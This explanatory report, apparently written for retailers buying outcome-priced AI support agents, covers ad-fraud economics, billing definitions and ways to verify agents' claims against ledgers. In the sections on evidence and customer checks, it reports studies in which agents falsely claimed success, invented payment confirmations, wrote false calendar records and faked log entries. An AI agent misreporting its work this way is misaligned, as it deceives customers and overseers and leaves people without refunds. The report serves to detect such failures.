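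The result changes if the winner values a genuine click at $5.00 and its rival at $1.00. The winner would lose too much by dropping out, so it sets no cap. If the rival won, it would cap its clicks at 1,000 and get 875 genuine ones in an average week, so it bids $0.875. The winner pays this for every click, real or fake. The search engine's average revenue rises to about $1,094, and the extra $94 comes out of the winner's profit.

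| Fake clicks per week | Advertisers | Price per click | Average clicks paid for | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either pair | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 250, known | Either pair | $0.80 | 1,250 | $1,000 |
| 0 or 1,000, unpredictable | Equal | $0.75 | 1,000 | $750 |
| 0 or 1,000, unpredictable | One values clicks far more | $0.875 | 1,250 | $1,094 |

A search engine therefore has good reason to fight fraud when advertisers compete closely, but less when one advertiser has far more to gain than the rest, as in searches for that company's own brand. Advertisers can't see how hard the search engine is trying, so Wilbur and Zhu recommended a neutral auditor.

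Other researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about the industry. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) modelled publishers, networks and advertisers, and concluded that networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Weis, who worked at Google, said in a summary that a network with better filtering can gain an advantage over competitors. *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks* (Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya, 2008) also concluded that search engines have reason to invest in filters, since better ones benefit honest publishers and advertisers as well.

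These models differ partly in whether a company that filters badly loses business to a rival. Wilbur and Zhu modeled only one search engine, so advertisers couldn't switch to another. They doubted that competition would help much in practice. A search engine can't prove that its filter works without showing fraudsters how to get past it, and an advertiser that profits from clicks will probably buy them from every search engine anyway. Filtering gives a network the advantage that Weis described only if advertisers can tell, at least roughly, which network's clicks are better.

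The models also differ in how publishers respond. Asdemir and colleagues made the search engine responsible for giving publishers a reason to generate clicks honestly. If it counts too few clicks as invalid, the market reaction hurts it, which deters it from undercounting. Wilbur and Zhu let websites choose how much to cheat, but treated the amount of fraud on those sites as given when calculating the search engine's revenue. None of this work measured how networks behave. An advertiser that can trace sales back to each network has more reason to trust the optimistic models than one that sees only clicks.

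### Strict checks and fair pay

A network that wants to stop fraud can also reject honest traffic by mistake. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, by Chen, Kumar and Ray, models a network that chooses both how strict its fraud detector is and how much it pays publishers. A stricter detector catches more fake views and clicks but also refuses payment for more genuine ones. Honest publishers then lose income and may leave, and if they do, the remaining traffic is worth less to advertisers.

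Chen and colleagues found that as detection and faking both improve, the network should make its detector stricter and may sometimes need to pay publishers more, to compensate honest ones for the detector's mistakes. They also found that removing malicious publishers can backfire, because with fewer of them left, the network may relax its detector and raise its payments. Chen told George Mason University, in *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026), that this can lead the remaining malicious publishers to commit much more fraud.

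The retailer faces the same trade-off. A check might reject 90% of its 3,000 false reports but also wrongly reject 5% of the 57,000 true ones. The retailer would then pay for 54,150 true reports and 300 false ones, or $54,450 at the current fee. The vendor would lose $2,850 it had honestly earned and might reasonably refuse to renew. If the retailer raised the fee to $1.05, the vendor would recover nearly all of that money, and the bill would be about $57,200, still below the original $60,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of the check.

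### How false reports hurt honest vendors

An agent vendor often acts as both publisher and network. If it sells directly, it keeps the whole fee for a false report instead of a share. It usually has no outside publishers to keep honest, so the argument of Asdemir and colleagues applies mainly to platforms that sell other companies' agents. The argument from competition does apply to vendors if buyers can compare what they actually deliver.

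If they can't, they may discount everyone's reports. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, calculated this discount for a different case, in which AI agents browse the web and load ads that no person sees. If a human view is worth *v* to an advertiser, an agent view is worth nothing, and a share *a* of views come from agents, the advertiser will pay *v*(1 − *a*) for any view. Because it can't tell the views apart, it pays this same price for all of them, which is too much for agent views and too little for human ones.

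The same arithmetic can drive out honest agent vendors. Suppose a real resolution is worth $1.20 to buyers, and two vendors sell equal numbers of reported resolutions. The careful vendor's reports are 2% false and the careless vendor's are 20% false. A buyer who knows only the 11% average will pay up to $1.07 per report. The careless vendor needs only $0.80, but the careful vendor needs $1.10 because it spends money on checking its agent's work and earns nothing from the failures it admits. The careful vendor therefore leaves, even though buyers would have paid up to $1.18 for its reports if they could have recognised them. Buyers will then pay no more than $0.96 per report, since only the careless vendor is left.

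Economists call this adverse selection. The prices here are illustrative. Agent vendors may avoid the problem because they are few, sell under their own names and depend on renewals. Only 7% of enterprises in the survey preferred outcome-based pricing, which could be because buyers distrust the count or because they dislike bills they can't predict.

Each careless vendor bears only part of the harm it does to prices. Wilbur and Zhu made a similar point about websites that receive a share of ad revenue. Such a site has some reason not to cheat, because its fake clicks lower advertisers' bids, but one site's effect on bids is tiny when thousands of sites carry the same ads. They proposed letting advertisers bid separately for each site, so that a site with many fake clicks would earn less.

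With a single vendor, the retailer can set a separate price much more easily. If it knew that 5% of this vendor's reports were false, it could pay $0.95 for each of the 60,000 reports, or $57,000 in total. That is the correct price for 57,000 real resolutions, even if the retailer never learned which 3,000 reports were false. A good estimate of the rate can therefore prevent overpayment almost as well as catching every false report, but it doesn't help the customer still waiting for an $80 refund.

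A penalty clause can help separate careful vendors from careless ones before the contract begins. If the retailer catches 5% of false reports and charges $20 for each, the careful vendor in the example above expects to pay only two cents per report, while the careless one expects to pay twenty cents. If a vendor refuses the clause, the retailer should ask why, because the vendor may be careless or may just distrust the retailer's checks.

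### Invented AI reports at Kubient

The fraud case against Paul Roberts, the former chief executive of the advertising technology company Kubient, involved fabricated reports from an AI product. Kubient agreed to scan another company's data with KAI, its tool for detecting ad fraud, and the other company agreed to provide services in return for nearly the same fee. Neither did the work, but they paid each other $1.3 million, which Kubient improperly counted as revenue, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

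Roberts told employees to produce KAI reports from made-up figures, then used the reports to convince Kubient's auditors that the work had been done. Roberts also told investors that KAI was catching about 300% more ad fraud than the client's existing suppliers. But Kubient had never received any of the client's data, according to the Department of Justice's charging document. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, according to MLex's *Digital ad-tech firm founder sentenced to prison in US for fraud* (2025).

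Roberts deceived auditors and investors, and the client never received the fake reports, so the case is not an example of an agent vendor billing a deceived customer for invented work. Court cases are also a poor guide to how often that happens, because buyers sue only over false reports they have noticed. But the case does show that a report proves little when the company that claims to have done the work also writes the report. If the auditors had insisted on seeing the data that KAI was supposed to have scanned, Kubient would have had none to show them.

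## Choosing the event that triggers payment

The retailer can't count false reports until its contract defines what makes a report true. A vendor could bill for several events during or after a support conversation, such as a message, a change to an order, a customer who stops writing, a customer who says thanks, or a week without another complaint. Billing for later events brings the retailer closer to paying for what it wants. But later events usually take more work to check, and they make the vendor's income depend on things the vendor doesn't control.

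### One month under five definitions

The retailer's agent passes 40,000 conversations a month to staff, but 15,000 of those customers leave before anyone replies. Together with the 60,000 conversations that the agent doesn't pass on, this makes 75,000 that end without a reply from staff. The vendor bills for the 60,000, in which the customer goes silent or says thanks after the agent's answer. Of these customers, 48,000 don't contact the retailer again within seven days, and 22,000 confirm that the agent solved their problem. The figures here and in the table are illustrative.

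| Billable event | Number per month | Bill at $1.00 each | Fee that would keep the bill at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conversation | 100,000 | $100,000 | $0.60 |
| Conversation ends without a human | 75,000 | $75,000 | $0.80 |
| Customer goes silent or says thanks | 60,000 | $60,000 | $1.00 |
| No repeat contact within seven days | 48,000 | $48,000 | $1.25 |
| Customer confirms the solution | 22,000 | $22,000 | $2.73 |

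The service is the same in every row, but the highest bill is more than four times the lowest. A vendor would ask for a higher fee under a stricter definition, and a higher fee makes it more profitable to report a failure as a success. With a $5 penalty for each false report it catches, the retailer has to catch about 17% of false reports to remove the profit at a fee of $1.00, and about 35% at a fee of $2.73.

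Activity is the easiest event to check, because the retailer can compare the vendor's count with its own system logs. In an example from Salesforce, an agent compares two products for a customer and books a meeting. That costs $2 when Salesforce charges per conversation, or $0.30 to $0.60 when it charges for the three to six actions involved. An agent can inflate an action count by taking unnecessary steps. An honest vendor gets paid even when its agent fails at the task, so its main risk is earning less from an efficient agent than from an inefficient one.

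If the contract pays for every conversation that ends without a human reply, the retailer can check the count against its staff's replies. But the vendor can raise the count by making staff hard to reach. The 15,000 customers who gave up waiting would add $15,000 to the bill, even though the agent had already decided it couldn't help them. A vendor would earn less by handing over difficult cases promptly than by stalling.

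Many vendors bill for an assumed resolution, in which the customer gets an answer and stops replying. Software can confirm the silence at almost no cost, but not the reason for it. Having an employee who costs $30 an hour spend four minutes reading the transcript adds $2.00, twice the fee, and the employee may still not know whether the customer was satisfied or gave up. An agent can increase its assumed resolutions by giving answers that sound final or are tiring to argue with. In the retailer's month, 38,000 of the 60,000 billed customers never confirmed anything. A Zendesk customer complained in the forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024) that in about 60% of its "automated resolutions" the person had simply left. This definition suits an honest vendor fairly well, since contented customers often don't write back. The vendor loses a fee mainly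 when someone gets the right answer and asks for a person anyway.

A confirmed resolution requires the customer to say that the answer worked. The retailer can find these messages with a simple search, but the vendor goes unpaid for every satisfied customer who doesn't reply. The vendor can raise the number of confirmations by asking repeatedly, treating a polite "ok" as a yes, or asking too early. For example, a customer who has just read that an $80 refund is on its way will gladly confirm, with no way to know that the agent never issued it.

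The retailer could wait to see whether the result lasts. For the 20,000 cases that involve changing a record, it can check its own database for the refund or cancellation, which costs very little per case. However, a vendor that earns a fee for each change has a reason to make unnecessary ones. An agent might refund $80 to someone who only wanted to know when a parcel would arrive, and the refund would still appear in the database. The contract should therefore also require, as a condition of payment, that the retailer's policy allowed the change.

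For the other 40,000 cases, the best available sign is that the customer doesn't come back. To check this, the retailer has to recognise the same person across chat, email and phone, which takes some initial engineering, and then wait a week for each case. A vendor can't easily stop customers from calling again, but its agent can tell them to allow ten working days, which delays many complaints past the seven-day limit.

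An honest vendor risks losing payment when customers come back for other reasons. If only 3,000 of the 60,000 cases were really unresolved, as in the earlier example, at least 9,000 of the 12,000 returning customers had received what the vendor promised. If the retailer paid for only the other 48,000 cases, the vendor would lose at least $9,000 it had earned. The retailer can avoid most of this underpayment by counting only customers who come back about the same order or question, although someone then has to judge what counts as the same.

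### What four vendors count

Under the vendors' own definitions, a customer's silence can trigger payment, except at Sierra, where each buyer negotiates the definition. Fin's documents still use the company's former name, Intercom.

| Vendor | Does silence count as success? | How long does the vendor wait? | Is a handoff to staff free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Yes, after an answer | No fixed period, but a return to the same conversation cancels the fee | Yes, unless the buyer built the handoff into a procedure |
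| Salesforce (Help Agent) | Yes, after at least two turns | Two hours for messages, ten minutes for calls | Yes, unless the customer's last feedback is positive |
| Zendesk | Yes, if a language model judges the request resolved | 72 hours | Yes |
| Sierra | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | "In most cases" |

According to Sher in Fin's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the last answer was satisfactory or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". It doesn't charge for a greeting or when the customer ignores a clarifying question. But it does charge when a frustrated customer just leaves, unless the agent detects the frustration and hands the conversation over.

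The same page contains two rules that appear to conflict. Under the first, the buyer is not charged for a conversation if the customer asks for a human at any point. The second covers buyers who have set the agent to collect information before a handoff. Sher writes that if the customer asks for a human and then stops replying without giving that information, Fin marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. A buyer should find out which rule applies before signing.

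Salesforce uses a three-part test to decide whether to bill for a session, as a company executive explained to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative, and the session must end either without a handoff or with explicitly positive feedback. If the customer says nothing more and the session times out, Salesforce bills $2. Salesforce (2026) had announced that it would not charge when a customer "walks away unhappy", but under the test this holds only for customers who say they are unhappy. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, the executive replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab.

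Zendesk uses a language model to check a conversation only after 72 hours without a reply. It doesn't charge for conversations that fail the check, which it calls "contained" rather than "verified" resolutions. This improves on its 2024 rules for automatic email replies, under which Zendesk could charge if a customer clicked on a suggested article and then got no reply from staff for 72 hours.

Zendesk applies a looser standard in its dashboard than in its billing. Since May 2026, the dashboard's automated resolution rate has included contained cases as well as verified ones, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If an agent handles 100 conversations, of which 50 are verified and 10 contained, the reported rate rises from 50% to 60% without any change in the service. A buyer who uses that rate to judge the agent would count cases that failed verification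 by Zendesk's own model.

Sierra, another seller of support agents, doesn't publish a general definition. In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra promises to agree on clear criteria for each outcome in advance, and suggests charging by conversation for agents that only greet and route customers. According to its listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, it negotiates the price and the billing unit privately. A buyer with a good lawyer may get a better definition this way, but can't compare Sierra's terms with other sellers' before talking to its sales staff.

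None of the three published definitions requires anyone to check the payment ledger, so all three could trigger payment for the unissued refund. Suppose that a customer exchanges several messages with the agent, reads that $80 is on its way, and leaves. Six days later, the customer opens a new conversation to ask where the money is. Salesforce would have billed after two hours. Zendesk's model would probably have approved the conversation after 72 hours, since the text contains a clear promise and no complaint. Fin would also have billed, and its deduction wouldn't apply because the customer has to return to the same conversation to trigger it.

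### When Fin began to bill for handoffs

On March 12, 2026, Fin changed its billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes". Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* explains that the agent now handles longer tasks, in which a full resolution isn't always what the buyer wants. Outcomes include resolutions, accepted and rejected sales prospects, and "Procedure handoffs". A procedure is a set of steps the buyer writes for the agent, such as collecting details about a disputed payment and then passing the case to the billing team. Fin charges $0.99 if the agent completes those steps and hands the case over as instructed.

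This charge is reasonable in that the agent has saved the staff some work, but the buyer pays for both the agent and the employee who finishes the job. Suppose 10,000 of the retailer's 25,000 staffed conversations came through such a procedure. At the illustrative fee of $1.00, the monthly bill would rise from $60,000 to $70,000 with no more customers helped. The published resolution rate would not change, because Intercom excludes handoffs from it. Zendesk charges nothing when its agent collects data or checks a customer's identity before a handoff.

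The fee can also depend on where a manager types an instruction. Fin bills for a handoff if the agent makes it because of guidance in a specific procedure, but not if the same guidance is in the settings for the whole workspace. The change did not affect buyers who used the agent only to answer questions. Everyone else needed to check how they had set up their handoffs.

### How affiliates claimed eBay's sales

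Moving payment to a later event prevents some kinds of fraud and encourages others. In affiliate marketing, a website owner sends visitors to a shop and earns a commission only if they buy. Fake clicks alone earn nothing, and *A New Code of Conduct for Affiliate Marketing?* (Edelman, 2015) lists click-fraud botnets and invisible ads among the problems this model solves. Supervision remains difficult. *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2015) points out that merchants may deal with thousands of affiliates they have never met. It concludes that affiliate marketing, which The Economist called "the holy grail of online advertising" in 2005, was neither as easy nor as safe as its supporters had expected.

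eBay's two largest affiliates, Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, both went to prison for claiming commissions they had not earned. eBay paid an affiliate when someone clicked on its eBay link and then bought something, or took another action that earned eBay money, within a set period. A cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, recorded which affiliate should get the credit.

Dunning gave away two small applications that people could add to their web pages. One showed the locations of visitors to a MySpace profile, and the other showed who was linking to a website. According to *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, hidden code in both applications planted a cookie from Dunning's company, Kessler's Flying Circus, in visitors' browsers. The visitors had not clicked on an eBay link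 or even seen one, but if they used eBay soon afterwards, the company collected a commission.

This practice is called cookie stuffing. Suppose an affiliate plants cookies in a million browsers and 1% of their owners buy something on eBay before the cookies expire. At a commission of $2 per sale, the affiliate earns $20,000 for sales it did nothing to cause.

eBay paid Dunning's company about $5.2 million between May 2006 and June 2007. Dunning pleaded guilty to wire fraud in April 2013 but reserved the right to dispute how much of the money came from the scheme, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Laguna Niguel Man Pleads Guilty To Defrauding ebay*. For sentencing, the two sides agreed on a figure between $200,000 and $400,000, or roughly 4% to 8% of the commissions. That range was a negotiated figure, and the true amount may have been different. Prosecutors asked for 27 months in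 prison in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2014). The judge imposed 15 months, followed by three years of supervised release, and ordered no restitution because Dunning had settled separately with eBay.

Hogan, the top affiliate, reportedly received $28 million in commissions that eBay later said he had not earned, according to Small Business Trends (2014). A 2010 trade report, copied into the forum thread *Shawn Hogan*, put the indictment's figure at about $15.5 million between 2006 and June 2007. Both figures are totals that eBay paid, so they don't show how much was fraudulent. Hogan pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received five months in prison, a $25,000 fine and three years of supervised release, according to MarTech's *Top eBay Affiliate Sentenced To 5 Months In Prison For Wire Fraud*. In Dunning's case, prosecutors wrote that a defendant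 in a related case, apparently Hogan, had received a shorter sentence because the government had requested a "substantial and well-earned" reduction.

EcommerceBytes reported that both men alleged eBay employees had known about cookie stuffing and allowed it. The men had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but a buyer should still consider whether its own staff benefit from a high count. A support manager whose bonus depends on the agent's resolution rate has little reason to question that rate.

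The affiliates lied about having caused the sales, but the sales were real, so eBay could not have found the fraud by checking more carefully whether each one had happened. An agent vendor can also be paid for a result it didn't cause, even without lying. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, the agent gives a useless answer, and the parcel arrives the next morning. The customer doesn't write again, so the case passes the seven-day test and the vendor collects its dollar. The retailer would need a comparison group to find out how many of the 48,000 customers who didn't write again would have done the same without the agent.

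### Writing the definition clause

Few disputes with affiliates reach court. Merchants usually withhold unpaid commissions instead, according to Edelman's *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index*. The retailer could do the same with its vendor, but it needs a contract that specifies in advance which cases don't count. The table gives example terms.

| Point to settle | Terms for the retailer's contract |
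|---|---|
| Billable event | The agent answers the customer's question, or makes a change that the retailer's policy allows and its database confirms |
| Exclusions | Greetings, spam, tests, automatic notices, dropped calls, unanswered questions from the agent, and conversations in which the customer asks for a person |
| Time window | Seven days, or two days after any date the agent promised, whichever is later |
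| Duplicates | One fee per customer for each order or question within the window, across chat, email and phone |
| Reopened cases | If the customer returns about the same matter within the window, the vendor cancels the fee |
| Who decides | The retailer's order and contact records take precedence over the vendor's label |
| Changes | The definition stays fixed for the whole term unless both sides sign a new one |

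Some of the exclusions are worth writing down even though they may look obvious. A customer on Zendesk's forum reported that the company had counted an out-of-hours message as an automated resolution. Intercom counts a phone call as resolved if the caller gets at least one answer and the call then disconnects "for any reason", which would include a bad signal. Excluding every conversation in which the customer asks for a person costs an honest vendor some fees, but it removes any reward for keeping customers away from staff.

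The time window has to run past the date the agent promised, because a customer who expects a refund in ten days has no reason to complain on day seven. Extending the window to two days after the promised date also means an agent gains nothing by quoting a longer wait.

A limit of one fee per conversation doesn't prevent duplicate charges, because the vendor decides when a conversation ends. If sessions end after two hours, a customer who replies after three may start a second billable case about the same parcel. Charging per order or question avoids this, and still lets the vendor charge twice when a customer has two unrelated problems on the same day.

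The clause on who decides matters most when the two sides' records disagree. Salesforce then offers transcripts as evidence that it applied its rules correctly. A transcript can prove that a customer stopped replying, but not that a refund was issued. Fin and Zendesk (2026) both let buyers list the cases they were billed for, so the retailer could match each one to an order or a later complaint. The retailer should insist on such a list from any vendor, with a customer or order number for each case.

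Without the last clause, the vendor may be able to redefine the event partway through the contract. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), which sets the price of a Help Agent resolution in prepaid credits, allows the company to update its usage types and rates "from time to time". Fin emailed affected customers in February about its March change.

Under these terms, the vendor could still invoice 60,000 cases at the end of the month and cancel fees as customers return. If 2,000 of the 3,000 customers with unresolved cases came back in time, the retailer would recover $2,000. It would still pay $1,000 for the customers who gave up, unless it found from its database that a promised change was missing.

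## Getting records the vendor cannot write

Under the contract, the retailer's order and contact records take precedence over the vendor's label. This protects the retailer only if the vendor can't write those records, but an agent that issues refunds and cancels orders routinely works in the retailer's database. The retailer needs to know who can create or edit a record before relying on it.

### Evidence from weak to strong

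The table ranks five kinds of evidence that an agent did what it claimed. A tool call is a command that the agent sends to other software, for example to issue a refund.

| Evidence | Who controls it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The agent | Describes work that never happened |
| The vendor's dashboard | The vendor | Adds up the agent's own verdicts, or uses a looser definition than the contract |
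| The full log of tool calls | Usually the vendor | Leaves out calls, contains faked ones, or shows a command without its result |
| The buyer's system of record | The buyer, though the agent may fill in some fields | Contains a false entry by the agent, or a true entry that someone else caused |
| Confirmation from a bank or carrier | An outside company | Arrives late, covers few details, or contains that company's own mistakes |

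Baek and colleagues found cases in which the log contradicted the agent's account. One agent told a new employee by email that it had attached the company handbook. The email had no attachment, and the agent had noted earlier that it wouldn't be able to attach the file. Another agent told a customer seeking a refund that the company had rated them a "critical" risk, then reported that it had kept the rating from the customer.

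Logs are more useful for disproving claims than for proving them. If a complete log contains no command that could have issued a refund, the agent didn't issue one. Advani found that agents that falsely claimed success on the AppWorld tasks had typically looked things up repeatedly without changing anything. But a command to refund $80 shows only that the agent tried, unless the log also includes the payment system's reply. Agents can also fake entries, as some did in the Hugging Face incident. The retailer can guard against this by logging commands itself as they reach its systems.

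Even the buyer's database can contain the agent's unsupported claims. In a flight-booking test by Baek and colleagues, an agent clicked "Pay" and reported seeing a message that the payment was complete, although the page still showed the payment form. It then claimed to see reservation details that had never appeared. It added two flights to a real calendar, with a reservation number and the status "confirmed". Anyone checking the calendar would have found a record that supported the agent's claim.

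An agent could similarly type "refund issued" into a customer's file. The retailer should ignore that note and look for the ledger entry that the payment system creates after it sends the money. If the vendor hosts the customer database, as HubSpot does, the retailer can get a record of the refund from the firm that processes its card payments.

Asking an outside party can expose a false claim quickly. Uber sued five ad networks that had received a total of $70 million for promoting its app, according to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* Uber alleged in its complaint that two of them, BidMotion and Hydrane, had reported buying most of their ads through exchanges such as MoPub, but that MoPub, when asked, was "unaware of any such purchases". MoPub would have had records of the purchases, so Uber could check the networks' reports just by asking.

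The retailer's equivalents are the processor's settlement report, which lists refunds paid out, and the carrier's tracking data. The retailer should get both directly, because a copy that passes through the vendor is only as reliable as the vendor. Neither record is complete. For example, a bank can confirm that a customer received $80, but not that the retailer owed it.

### When the customer can check too

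An independent check might also make agents report more honestly. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, agents falsely claimed success in 45% and 47% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check, they did so in 3% of failures (15 of 442). Agents still failed about 11% of the telecom tasks, but they admitted 79% of those failures, compared with 38% for airline and 28% for retail.

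Advani calls this an observation and doesn't claim that the customer's access caused it. The data include only one set of tasks of this kind, and it differs from the others in more ways than who can check. The labels may also matter, since Advani searched for phrases that an agent is more likely to use when discussing a refund than when discussing a faulty phone.

Results from AppWorld weakly support the idea that agents make fewer false claims when failure is harder to hide. Among failed runs in which the agent gave a verdict, it claimed success in 94.5% of the Spotify tasks and 65.2% of the Amazon tasks, which is lower but still high. Advani notes that the Amazon tasks required concrete actions, such as placing an order, while the Spotify tasks involved more reading.

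The retailer can give its customers a similar check at little cost. The payment system can email the customer automatically when it sends a refund, without involving the agent. If the agent tells customers to expect that email within a minute, a customer who doesn't receive it can object before the conversation ends. The emails would be worth sending even if they had no effect on the agent, because the retailer would hear about missing refunds sooner.

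### How advertisers check who is selling

In 2017, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, introduced ads.txt to make it harder to impersonate publishers, as Methbot did. A publisher posts a file on its own website that lists each exchange allowed to sell its ads, the publisher's account number there, and whether the account belongs to the publisher or a reseller. Fraudsters who offer ad space under a newspaper's name can't add their own account to that newspaper's file.

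In a second file, sellers.json, each exchange lists the account numbers it pays and, unless it marks them as confidential, the companies behind them. An offer of ad space should include a list of every firm that handled it. The buyer's software starts with the last exchange, checks that the exchange's file lists the previous firm in the chain, and works back to the publisher. It then checks the sellers against the publisher's ads.txt file.

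Display & Video 360, a Google tool for buying ads, blocks an offer if the chain of sellers is empty or includes a seller missing from the publisher's file, according to Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*. By default, the tool doesn't buy from websites or mobile apps that have no file, but it does buy from television apps without one.

These checks fail when unrelated websites share an account. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) gives the example of a reputable sports site that lends its account number to a fake sports news site for a share of the revenue. The fake site puts the number in its own ads.txt file, and the exchange's file contains the number too, so the fake site passes the basic checks. A buyer could reject every website that doesn't belong to the named account holder, but that would also block the sports site's legitimate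 sister sites.

In February 2022, Vekaria and colleagues found about 79,000 accounts that were each listed by more than one website, and by 70 on average. Many of these shared accounts may have been harmless, and a listing doesn't prove that a site used the account. The researchers therefore loaded 669 misinformation sites and confirmed from the ad traffic that the sites were using 297 shared accounts across 38 exchanges. Ads from 55 reputable brands, including Nike and Intel, appeared on such sites.

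Honest publishers also kept poor records. In a comparison group of 251 ordinary websites, 65% listed at least one account number that the exchange's file didn't contain, compared with 83% of misinformation sites of similar popularity. A buyer that treated every mismatch as fraud would have rejected most of the ordinary sites. Exchanges could check accounts more carefully, but *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) argues that ad networks have little incentive to, because stricter checks would reduce the volume they trade.

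An account number in the right file shows that the account exists, but it doesn't show that this website earned the money. The retailer could make the same mistake by accepting any refund to a customer in its ledger as proof of any claim about that customer. If two conversations concern the same $80 refund, the ledger entry would support the claims from both unless the retailer lets each entry match only one claim.

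Advertisers also have to connect an ad click on a phone with a later app install. If the ad network passes on the phone's device identifier, the advertiser's measurement firm can look for the same identifier when someone first opens the app. Otherwise, the firm has to guess from traits such as the phone's model and internet address, a method called fingerprinting. Many phones share these traits, so if a network reports enough fake clicks, some will match real installs by chance.

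Uber alleged that BidMotion and Hydrane almost never passed on device identifiers, although they claimed to place ads only in mobile apps. Nearly every install credited to them therefore depended on fingerprinting, which Uber described in its complaint as far more susceptible to fraud. An identifier is stronger evidence, but it shows only which phone installed the app, so a network that already knows the identifier can still report a click that never happened.

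### Matching 20,000 claimed changes

If the retailer matched claims to refunds by customer and week, it would be relying on something like fingerprinting. Suppose the agent claims 500 refunds it did not issue, and 150 of those customers complain and get their money from staff within seven days. If the retailer accepted any refund to the same customer that week as a match, it would credit the agent with all 150. These figures and the retailer's other figures below are illustrative.

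The retailer's system should issue a job number for each customer order or question. The agent has to include the number in every command, and the database stores it with the resulting change. If the vendor chose the numbers, it could search the records at the end of the month for refunds that staff had made and attach job numbers to them. The agent also needs a login that no employee uses.

Suppose the agent reports refunding $80 of a $120 order. Just before carrying out the command, the retailer's system saves the state of the order, with $120 paid and nothing refunded. It saves the state again afterwards, when the refund should appear. The retailer needs both records because the final state may have been correct before the agent did anything. For example, if a customer asks for delivery to an address already on file, the agent could claim a change it never made.

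The retailer then compares the customer, order and amount in the ledger with the vendor's claim and with what the agent told the customer. Checking only that a refund exists would not catch one that went to the wrong person or was for $8 instead of $80. The system marks each ledger entry as used once it has matched a claim.

The retailer also has to check that a change lasts, so it repeats the comparison at the end of the contract's time window. A refund can bounce because the customer has closed the account, which the processor's settlement report would show. A warehouse can also ship an order that the database lists as cancelled, and the parcel would then appear in the carrier's data.

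Claims that fail any of these tests go on a list of unmatched claims. In the example below, 1,100 of the 20,000 claims are on that list. Staff clear 100 of them, mostly because the ledger recorded a change late or the customer had asked to reverse it.

| Problem | Unmatched claims | Cleared by staff | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job number missing or already used | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| No change in the record | 640 | 80 | 560 |
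| Wrong customer, order or amount | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Change did not last | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Total | 1,100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Rejecting 1,000 claims saves the retailer $1,000 in fees. Investigating all 1,100 mismatches would cost $2,200 at $2.00 of staff time each, so the retailer may prefer to make the vendor explain them. The list of mismatches is worth more than the saved fees because it can show which customers are still waiting for refunds. If 400 of the 560 missing changes are refunds averaging $80, those customers are owed $32,000, and the retailer can pay them before they complain. If the month contains 3,000 false reports in all, the other 2,000 are among the 40,000 answers, which leave no record to match.

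The retailer should also look for changes made under the agent's login that match no claim. The vendor doesn't bill for them, so they are easy to overlook. An agent might issue a refund, fail to report it, and pass the conversation to an employee, who refunds the customer again.

### Correct records of bad work

A refund can pass all these tests even if the agent should not have issued it. In the refund test by Baek and colleagues, company policy required a supervisor to review customers with a critical risk rating. If the agent had ignored this policy and issued the refund, the ledger would still have shown the right customer and amount.

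This may be common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of reported successes on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. The retailer can catch some breaches automatically by checking the saved order against its rules, for example that the purchase is less than 30 days old and the refund doesn't exceed the price. But a ledger can't show whether the headphones were broken or whether the customer wanted a refund.

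The record also leaves out what the agent disclosed during the task. Baek and colleagues tested agents on a query about a late laptop, in which a pushy customer asked for confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's version of the test, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the task correctly but only 43% and 47% of the criteria for handling data safely.

### Signed requests and receipts

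Matching depends on knowing which commands came from the agent. A login helps, but anyone who has the password can use it. A digital signature is harder to forge. The sender uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature for each message. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to sign requests to websites. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, and each signed request can point to that address. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the matching private key. It doesn't prove that the operator is honest, that the request is authorised, or that the agent did anything useful.

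Under the draft, the signature may cover only the website's name. Anyone who intercepts such a request could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires, which the draft recommends be within 24 hours. Signing the specific page and action limits which requests the signature can be used for, and including a random number that the site accepts only once prevents reuse. The signature covers the body of the request only if the sender adds a code computed from the body and signs that too. A refund command would normally carry the amount in the body, so without this code, someone could change $8 to $80 and the signature would still be valid. The retailer should require all these protections for any command that moves money.

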